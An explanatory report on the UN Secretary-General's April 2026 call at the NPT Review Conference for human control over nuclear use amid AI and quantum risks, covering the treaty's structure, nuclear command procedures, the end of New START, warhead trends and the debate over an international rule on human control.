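# Guterres's April 2026 warning to the NPT Review Conference on AI, quantum computing and nuclear weapons

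## What Guterres said, and how the treaty and nuclear command systems work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties, which normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to assess how it is working. The eleventh conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 27 April 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the delegates that artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing were adding to the nuclear danger, and that the treaty had to make sure humanity never gave up control over the use of nuclear weapons. The delegates negotiated for four weeks but did not agree on a text.

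### The speech

*Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties* is mostly about nuclear weapons and the treaty rather than computing. Guterres began with the General Assembly's first resolution, which in 1946 set the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, and with the school drills and fallout shelters of the Cold War. He told the delegates that the world had since fallen into "collective amnesia", citing renewed nuclear threats, growing arsenals and military budgets, talk of a return to nuclear testing, and governments that openly consider acquiring the weapons. He summed up the situation by saying "Arms control is dying". The NPT had been eroding too, he said, because states had not fulfilled their commitments and had stopped trusting one another.

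He then made two requests. The first was that countries keep the promises they have already made under the treaty, without conditions or delays. He said this meant reinforcing the norm against nuclear testing, strengthening the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and agreeing on measures to prevent nuclear war. These are all long-standing topics at Review Conferences. The second was that the discussions "lay the groundwork for the Treaty to evolve", and he raised technology as part of this request.

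In a five-sentence passage, Guterres said the nuclear threat is "compounded by new dangers from rapidly evolving technologies", and gave AI and quantum computing as examples. He said the treaty is not a relic "frozen in amber" and must address how new technologies affect nuclear arms. It must ensure that, "until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humanity never cedes control over ...". He ended the passage with the benefits of nuclear science for development.

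Guterres did not explain how either technology makes nuclear war more likely, so a listener could not tell whether he was worried about a computer that launches missiles, a false alarm from an early-warning program, broken encryption, or something else. He did not define "control" or "cede". His sentence about ceding control does not mention machines, and the audience could infer what he meant only because it followed his remark on AI. He also did not say whether the treaty should evolve through a formal amendment, a political text adopted by a Review Conference, or some other route. Definitions would be unusual in an opening address of a few minutes, but the delegates who took up the idea had to supply these details themselves.

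The words "until nuclear weapons are eliminated" make the demand for human control an interim measure on the way to disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons suspect that rules for handling the weapons safely will become an excuse for keeping them. A demand with no end date could sound like permission to keep a carefully managed arsenal forever.

Small changes in wording also change how much the demand covers. In the speech, Guterres referred only to control over "their use". Lennon's *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*, the UN's own news report of the day, describes him as insisting that humanity never cede control over the weapons themselves, which would cover custody, maintenance and security as well as use.

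### What was new in April 2026

Guterres did not mention AI in his speech to the previous Review Conference in 2022. *Secretary-General's remarks to the Tenth Review Conference of the Parties* (Guterres, 2022) proposed five areas for action. The closest any of them came to his 2026 request was a plea to keep the treaty "fit-for-purpose".

Guterres raised the principle of human control the following year, at the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he asked states to accept as a general principle that nuclear weapons need human agency and control, which "should never be withdrawn". In June 2024 he put the principle more narrowly to a Washington advocacy and research group. In *Secretary-General's video message to the Annual Conference of the Arms Control Association* (Guterres, 2024), he called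 for all countries to agree that "humans, not machines or algorithms" make any decision on nuclear use.

That December he went much further. According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and something to avoid "at all costs". Read literally, this would rule out even software that helps a radar operator, as well as a machine that decides to launch. He also mentioned quantum computing in the speech, but as a threat to digital security in general, warning that quantum AI systems could breach the strongest defences.

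By September 2025 he had returned to the narrower formula. He told the Security Council that, for as long as nuclear weapons exist, "any decision on their use must rest with humans, not machines", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, from the UN's regional information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), prints the same words. Two days later, at a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament, he asked states that possess nuclear weapons to ensure that humans keep full responsibility and accountability for any decision to use them (Guterres, 2025, *Secretary-General's remarks at the Plenary Meeting on the International Day*). He did not mention AI by name.

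The principle was almost three years old when Guterres brought it to the NPT. Earlier he had asked countries, or the Security Council, to agree on it. In April 2026 he called for action through a specific treaty, which has legal obligations and whose conference was already in session. He also linked quantum computing directly to the nuclear threat, which he had not done in his December 2024 speech.

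The demand became vaguer when the wording changed from "Any decision on their use must rest with humans" to "never cedes control", which doesn't specify the decision or who might make it. More specific language was available at the time. Inter Press Service's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) had described the UN in March as opposed to putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Guterres was more specific again on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that AI in those command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe" and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

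### The bargain in the treaty

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that detonated a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the Greek newspaper To Vima explains. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

Five of the treaty's eleven articles contain the core of the deal:

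- **Article I** binds the nuclear-weapon states. In the words of the United Nations' *Treaty Text* (2010), they may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". They may not transfer control over the weapons either, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them.
- **Article II** is the matching promise from the other side: non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
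- **Article III** requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. These are the accounting rules and inspections by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
- **Article IV** protects the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to cooperate on it.
- **Article VI** obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

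vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, an entry in a legal reference work, describes Articles IV and VI as what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return for giving up the bomb. The two sides of the exchange are not equally firm. Inspectors check the promise in Article II. Article VI sets no deadline and no numbers, and the treaty gives nobody the task of checking compliance with it. Most quarrels at Review Conferences come back to this difference, and so does Guterres's request that states keep their promises "without caveats".

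None of the treaty's articles deals with how a nuclear-weapon state commands its own arsenal. Articles I and II use the word "control", but in the context of handing weapons over to somebody else. The drafters in the 1960s were thinking of allies who might gain control over the use of nuclear weapons through shared nuclear forces. One could argue that software is also a "recipient whatsoever", but the drafting history offers little support for that reading. A demand that humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons therefore goes beyond the treaty's subject matter, even though the treaty also uses the word "control".

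An NPT commitment on human control would also not cover every nuclear arsenal. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but only the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states are undisputed parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea rejects the treaty and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts it among the 191 parties because the legality of that withdrawal remains in dispute.

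### How a Review Conference decides

Article VIII of the treaty provides for a review conference every five years. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, explains in *NPT Review Conference 2026* that a preparatory committee meets in each of the three preceding years to settle the agenda and the officers, and that the conference then assesses the treaty and tries to agree on next steps. The conference uses UN premises but is not a UN meeting. The European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021) stresses that these are meetings of the treaty's parties, who pay for them and follow their own rules of procedure. The Secretary-General speaks by invitation and cannot vote or propose a text.

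The main product of a successful conference is an outcome document, which the parties adopt by consensus, meaning that none formally objects. A state can criticize the document in its closing statement and still let it pass. But any party, large or small, can block it with a formal objection.

The rules permit votes. The United Nations draft rules for the 2010 conference allow the president to "ascertain consensus, put questions to the vote and announce decisions". On matters of substance, the parties must first exhaust every effort at consensus, after which a two-thirds majority is enough. They have never adopted an outcome document by vote. A practical reason is that a disarmament commitment would change little if the states with nuclear weapons had voted against it.

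States are reluctant to vote even on minor matters. On the first day of the 2026 conference, the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and others objected to Iran's nomination as a vice-president, a largely ceremonial post. Lennon reports that the objectors agreed to formally dissociate themselves from the decision, and nobody called a vote.

The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without one. The British think tank BASIC published *The False Binary* (2026) just before the 2026 conference. The paper found that states worried a third failure would damage the treaty's legitimacy, and argued that they should prepare for results other than full consensus or nothing.

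The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, did not submit his last draft for adoption, and that draft no longer contained the earlier language on human control. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) attribute the breakdown largely to a line on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on and Iran refused.

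### From detection to launch

What it would mean to cede control over the use of a nuclear weapon depends on how states order its use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to watch for a nuclear attack, order the use of its own weapons and prevent anyone from using them without an order. Details differ from country to country, and much is secret. The American sequence is the best documented. In outline, it runs as follows when the warning is of incoming missiles.

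1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute of launch. Ground radars see the missiles only later, once they have risen above the horizon.
2. **Assessment.** Crews at warning centres compare the signals and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. They look for agreement between satellites and radars, because the same fault is unlikely to fool both.
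3. **Conference.** If the warning holds up, officers connect the president by secure line with senior commanders and advisers, who describe the attack and the prepared options for a response.
4. **Decision.** The president chooses an option, or chooses to wait. Advisers can object, but the president does not need their agreement.
5. **Authentication.** An officer at a command centre issues a challenge code and the president answers from a card. This establishes who is giving the order. It does not test whether the order is wise.
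6. **Transmission.** The command centre sends a short coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers over several separate channels, in case some of them fail.
7. **Launch.** The crews check the message against codes that they hold themselves, and at least two people must act together to fire. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after that.

The time available depends on geography. A land-based intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes, or less. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, some flights would take under 10 minutes.

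If incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, detecting them, assessing the threat and getting the president on the line may use up ten. Authenticating the order, transmitting it and launching take around five more, and missiles in silos have to be clear of their fields before the first warheads arrive. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide, though some published estimates go as low as six. If the attack comes from a nearby submarine, there may be no time to decide.

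This deadline applies only to launch on warning, which means firing after an attack has been detected but before it lands. A government prepared to absorb the first strike and retaliate with surviving submarines can take hours or days to respond. The time pressure therefore comes partly from physics and partly from a choice about how to use vulnerable land-based missiles. It matters for AI because shorter deadlines make it more tempting to let software do some of the work and leave people less time to check the result.

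### Where AI could enter

AI could in principle assist at every one of these steps. The table lists possibilities, not known deployments.

| Step | What AI could do | What an error could cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Separate missile plumes from other heat sources | A false alarm, or a missed launch |
| Assessment | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data; estimate targets | Unwarranted confidence that an attack is real |
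| Conference | Summarise the situation; forecast the enemy's reaction; rank options | A skewed picture or menu of choices |
| Decision | Recommend an option, or select one | Bad advice, or a war that no person ordered |
| Authentication | Check a voice or face; detect forgeries | Rejection of a real order, or acceptance of a fake one |
| Transmission | Route messages around damaged or jammed links | A late or lost order |
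| Launch | Update targets and flight paths; replace the firing crew | The wrong target, or a launch without an order |

Most of these uses are decision support, in which software gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, and a person then decides. In automated launch, the system goes from warning to firing without needing anyone's approval. The two differ in whether there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must agree to the action before the system can complete it. A few of the uses in the table fit neither category. For example, software that reroutes a message after the president has given an order neither informs the decision nor replaces it.

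Automated launch does not require AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to send launch orders to its missiles if an attack killed the leadership. It used sensors to detect signs of nuclear explosions and rockets to broadcast the order in flight. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the one that entered service left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not have prohibited the automatic version, which needed only fixed rules, but a requirement for human control would have. On this point, Guterres's April 2026 wording was better than the December 2024 warning against integrating AI.

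His formula is less clear about decision support. The September 2025 wording, that any decision must rest with humans, excludes automated launch but seems to exclude nothing else in the table. The April 2026 wording also clearly excludes automated launch, and whether it excludes anything more depends on what counts as control. A president who has ten minutes and sees only what a program has selected and ranked still formally makes the decision, but may have no way of finding out that the program is wrong.

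## The decline of nuclear arms control behind the warning

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, less than three months before Guterres told the conference that "Arms control is dying". The two countries own about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads and have not agreed on a replacement. Guterres also made specific claims about warhead numbers, military spending, nuclear testing and governments that are considering getting nuclear weapons. Some of these claims are accurate, and others are partly wrong or hard to verify.

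### What New START limited

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 2010. It covered strategic weapons, which are those built to reach the other country's homeland. Each side could have at most:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, including those not deployed.

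The limits did not apply to warheads in storage, to shorter-range (tactical) weapons or to any other country. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives higher totals than the treaty did because it includes the weapons stored at bomber bases.

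Twice a year, each country gave the other a full list of its strategic forces. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and changes. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers.

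These counts were valuable because satellites can photograph silos and submarines but cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Both countries can load more warheads onto their existing missiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that the United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and that half of those missiles could carry up to three. Its submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average but have room for eight. It has another 1,930 usable warheads in storage, most of them for strategic weapons. Russia has 2,604 in storage, of which about 810 are strategic.

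### How the treaty ended

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, the only extension its terms allowed. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors back in, and in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its participation. It promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own. When the limits expired, neither side had been able to properly verify the other's compliance for three years.

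In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded just after the expiry, mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described no such talks. Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

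Each of the three governments blames somebody else:

- The United States says it gave Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Several delegations told the Arms Control Association, the Washington advocacy group, that they did not know how detailed these were or exactly what they contained, as it reports in *The 11th NPT RevCon*.
- Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told the state news agency that the treaty lapsed because Washington wanted to be free to enlarge its deployed forces (Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026)).
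- China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, told the NPT conference that the American call for multilateral talks was an attempt to shift the burden of disarmament to other countries, and that China had no interest in it.

After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected the American proposal too, saying the conditions for a strategic dialogue were lacking (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026). By September the Kremlin sounded more eager. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 16 November the US ambassador to NATO said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

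Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days later. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 summit statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not say when the dialogue would start, and their declaration did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group considered the outcome a success for China, which had avoided committing to a three-way negotiation that it regards as unfair (quoted in Cole, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, 2026).

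### Are warheads on the rise?

Guterres said that the world's count of nuclear warheads was growing, for the "first time in decades". This is true of warheads that armed forces could use, but not of all warheads in existence. The difference is made up of retired warheads that the owners have not yet taken apart. Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI estimates for January of each year are:

| State | Usable, 2025 | Usable, 2026 | All, 2025 | All, 2026 |
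| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,177 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,459 | 5,420 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,241** | **12,187** |

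Usable warheads rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of these, but Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian increase largely to their reassessment of its tactical weapons, so Russia did not necessarily build 91 warheads in a year. The other 40 are in China, India and North Korea. The total fell by 54 because the United States and Russia dismantled retired warheads faster than others added new ones. It would have fallen further if the researchers had not added 80 old French warheads that they assume are still waiting to be dismantled.

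By 2025, the number of usable warheads had risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid. Guterres's phrase "first time in decades" therefore fits the period since about 2017. The number of warheads is still far below the 1986 total of about 70,300, and most of the reduction took place in the 1990s.

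SIPRI, the FAS and the Ban Monitor are not fully independent sources, because they rely on the same small group of researchers. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda write the SIPRI chapter and also lead the FAS count, and the FAS helps to produce the Ban Monitor. Even so, the published changes differ. The Ban Monitor had usable warheads up by 141 and the total down by 144, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The researchers revise their figures for earlier years as they learn more, and a revision can create or erase a change of a hundred warheads, so the long-run trend is more reliable than any single year's figure.

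SIPRI expects the total to start rising too in the coming years, because dismantlement is slowing while states deploy new weapons faster (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

### China and France

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but fewer warheads. The US Department of Defense expected it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China cites this gap when it refuses to join three-way reduction talks. US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw responded at the NPT conference that China has increased its arsenal severalfold in fifteen years while keeping its plans secret.

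China may also be changing how it operates its nuclear forces. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles, which made a quick launch impossible. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now keep about 34 warheads on deployed forces, though they stress the uncertainty. They also cite a Pentagon assessment that China is moving towards launch on warning. Its infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the warning. In November 2025 China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. That pledge is compatible with launch on warning, since a state can promise not to start a nuclear war and still plan to fire before the enemy's missiles land. But such a plan would give China as little time to decide as Russia and the United States already have.

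France had about 290 usable warheads at the start of 2026. In March President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase, without saying how large, and announced that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. He also introduced a strategy of "forward" deterrence, under which French nuclear-armed aircraft could deploy temporarily in other European countries. By June ten countries were consulting France or had said they wanted to, according to the Arms Control Association. They included Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which has its own nuclear weapons. France and Britain had declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

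European governments want this because they fear Russia and doubt that the United States would defend them. Critics within the NPT see it as more countries depending on nuclear weapons. Both views are accurate, and the French case shows that a decision governments consider defensive can still add warheads and reduce openness.

### The military spending figure

Guterres said global military spending "soared to $2.7 trillion last year", which would mean 2025. Lennon's UN news report also assigned the figure to 2025. But SIPRI's first estimate for that year, released on the day of the speech, was $2.887 trillion (SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026)). Guterres's figure matches SIPRI's 2024 estimate of $2.72 trillion. He also said military spending was thirteen times development aid, which implies about $208 billion of aid, close to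 the 2024 total of $212 billion. His figure was therefore too low for 2025, and the correct one strengthens his point.

However, total military spending is weak evidence about nuclear weapons. It includes salaries, fuel and pensions, and the war in Ukraine accounts for much of the recent change. US spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, but the United States increased its investment in nuclear forces that year.

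### Nuclear testing

On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Trump did not make clear whether he meant tests of delivery vehicles like these or explosive tests. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and only North Korea has openly conducted one this century.

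The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force because it still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have mostly refrained from testing anyway, and a global network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions.

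At the NPT conference, Yeaw repeated an American allegation that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test in 2020. Sun replied that China strictly observes its moratorium, and warned of "grave consequences" if testing resumed. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute because the seismic signal from a very small explosion, or one in a large underground cavity, can be hard to tell from that of a minor earthquake or a mining blast. Kimball (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the United States, Britain and France endorsed talks on better ways to detect tests of any size. Better detection would be a practical response to the allegation, but it would require access to test sites that none of the powers has yet granted its rivals.

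Guterres's phrase "back on the table" is fair, because a US president has threatened to resume nuclear testing and his government has accused China of already testing, which could become a justification for US tests. In June 2026 Kimball still described the American move as a threat.

### Which governments are considering the bomb?

Guterres's claim that governments were "openly mulling the acquisition" of nuclear weapons is the hardest to check, because he did not name any of them. A few leaders have raised the possibility for their own countries, usually conditionally. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in January 2023 that his country could build its own if the threat from North Korea got worse, though his government soon played this down. In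 March 2025, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons.

There is much more evidence of countries seeking protection from another country's nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that Polish officials want to host American nuclear bombs, and that Finland and Sweden have said they might accept them in wartime. When Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis. He also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact.

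Hosting nuclear weapons is different from acquiring them, because under NATO's arrangements the United States keeps custody of its bombs. NATO members maintain that this complies with the NPT, but many other parties to the treaty object that it gives non-nuclear-weapon states a role in nuclear war. Guterres's claim is correct if statements like Tusk's count as considering acquisition, but none of these three governments has announced a weapons programme.

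### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Iran is a party to the NPT and had placed these facilities under IAEA safeguards. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel began a second and larger war. The NPT conference opened two months later with the conflict unresolved. In mid-June, Washington and Tehran were about to sign a memorandum to end the war and allow 60 days of nuclear talks, according to *What the NPT RevCon Tells Us About the Nuclear Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026). By November the two countries were in what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls "a frozen war of rival blockades".

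Supporters of the strikes blame Iran for the strain on the treaty. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade and far beyond what its power reactor needs. The day before Israel's first attack, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the conference that the threat from Iran's and North Korea's programmes was "intolerable" for every party (Dawn's *NPT signatories fear 'looming' risk of nuclear arms race*).

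Opponents of the strikes point out that the United States, a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Israel, a nuclear-armed country outside it, bombed Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state that had accepted inspections. Other governments could conclude that membership offers little protection and that North Korea was safer because it left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Whether any government has reached that conclusion is unknown, but the strikes have made it easier to argue.

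The attacks may have destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but they also left other countries less certain about what remained. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors could measure Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which the agency estimated at about 440 kilograms. After the strikes, they lost access to the main sites and could no longer confirm where the material was. A year later, negotiators still had to arrange for inspectors to return and establish a new baseline.

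### Two explanations for the decline

The nuclear-weapon states say they cannot disarm while the world is becoming more dangerous, but they disagree about who made it so. Each describes its own arsenal as a response to somebody else's. The United States points to China's build-up, Russia and China point to the United States, and France and Britain are worried about Russia.

Many non-nuclear-weapon states and disarmament groups argue that the five nuclear-weapon states have neglected Article VI, which requires negotiations on disarmament. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with it. He notes that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits on their arsenals, and that the United States and Russia have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. A critic quoted in UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks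 up without consensus* (2026) called it "simply wrong" to expect other countries to keep their non-proliferation promises if the nuclear-weapon states do not keep theirs.

The security explanation works well for some decisions. France's enlargement of its arsenal followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Trump's doubts about NATO, and is hard to imagine without them. But the explanation works less well for the decline as a whole. The deep cuts came in the 1990s and slowed long before the present crisis. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, when its relations with Russia were comparatively good. Usable stockpiles began to grow around 2017, when New START was in force and the United States and Russia were still inspecting each other's missiles.

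A bad security environment also does not rule out the negotiations that Article VI requires. Washington and Moscow negotiated through much of the Cold War despite distrusting each other. Hostility can explain why talks fail to produce a treaty, but it is a weaker excuse for not holding any. But no country can negotiate alone. Russia offered to keep the old limits for a year but would not let inspectors back in. The United States wants China to join talks, but China refuses to until the other two have made large cuts. Each position has some logic, and together they have prevented any talks from starting. Kimball proposes that all five freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, with verification. This would be simpler than a new reduction treaty, but China would have to stop filling its new silos.

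### From inspections to inference

Guterres presented the decline of arms control and the rise of new technologies as separate dangers. One connection between them is that when states lose inspections and data exchanges, they have to infer more about their rivals' activities from satellite images, intercepted signals and other indirect evidence. AI and other software can help because there is far more of this material than human analysts can examine. This is a reason to expect states to rely more on AI, though there is no public evidence that any state has adopted it because New START lapsed.

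Researchers who count warheads have the same problem. Kristensen and Korda write that the end of the treaty removed a source of official data on American and Russian deployments. They now estimate that Russia has about 1,596 strategic warheads on ballistic missiles, above the old limit of 1,550. Russia might have loaded extra warheads, or the estimate might be a few dozen too high. Inspectors could have helped settle the question by opening missiles and counting. Without that access, a cautious military planner may assume that Russia has loaded extra warheads, and planners in Moscow have to make similar guesses about American missiles.

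Satellite images may not show whether a site holds nuclear weapons. In Belarus, analysts have identified a depot near the town of Asipovichy with new fences, high-security garages, a rail transfer site and radiation monitors, all typical of nuclear storage. The Belarusian president says that dozens of Russian warheads are in the country, yet Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence in the images that any had arrived. An image-recognition program could quickly find similar features across thousands of sites, but it could not determine what was inside the garages.

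The loss of inspections also makes this kind of software harder to check. To measure how often a program is wrong about missile loads, its developers need cases where they know the right answer, and New START inspections supplied some every year. Old inspection results are still useful, but will become less useful as countries change their missiles and practices. A system's confidence could then rise as it processes more images, while its developers have fewer ways to find its mistakes.

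Better sensors can still reduce danger. During the Cold War, satellites made the first arms control treaties possible because each side could count the other's silos without needing its permission. A separate 1988 agreement still requires the United States and Russia to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Kristensen and Korda believe that AI in nuclear command systems mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, rather than targeting or advice in a crisis.

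The problem becomes more serious when a government has only minutes to interpret what it sees. Russia has fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine several times with conventional warheads, but the missile can also carry nuclear ones. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea also have missiles that can carry either kind. The launch looks the same to a warning satellite whichever warhead the missile carries. Governments have to judge which it is from other information, such as where the missile was based, what its crew had been doing and how the attacker has behaved before. If software assembles that information, the people receiving its answer may have no inspection record to check it against and no time to look for one.

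## The case for an international rule on human control of nuclear weapons

The more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have no say in what software the nuclear-armed states put into their command systems, but an error in that software could still kill people in those countries. Many of their governments want an international rule that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons exist. They argue partly from facts about machines and rival militaries, and partly from a moral view about who may decide to use nuclear weapons.

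### Who wants a rule

Proposals for human control over NC3 had "unusually broad support" at the 2026 Review Conference, according to Sethi and Samudra's *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026). The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, endorsed some version of the idea, as did Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that a state cannot delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. The language on human control disappeared from the drafts after Russia objected.

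These governments disagree about nuclear weapons in general. Mexico, Indonesia and Cambodia belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons. Its members made their own appeal for human control in December 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Switzerland has not joined the TPNW, and South Korea relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. Both had also signed the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament's working paper *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), along with US allies such as Germany, Japan and Canada. A government can favour human control whether it thinks nuclear deterrence keeps the peace or endangers it, which probably explains why the idea attracted such different supporters.

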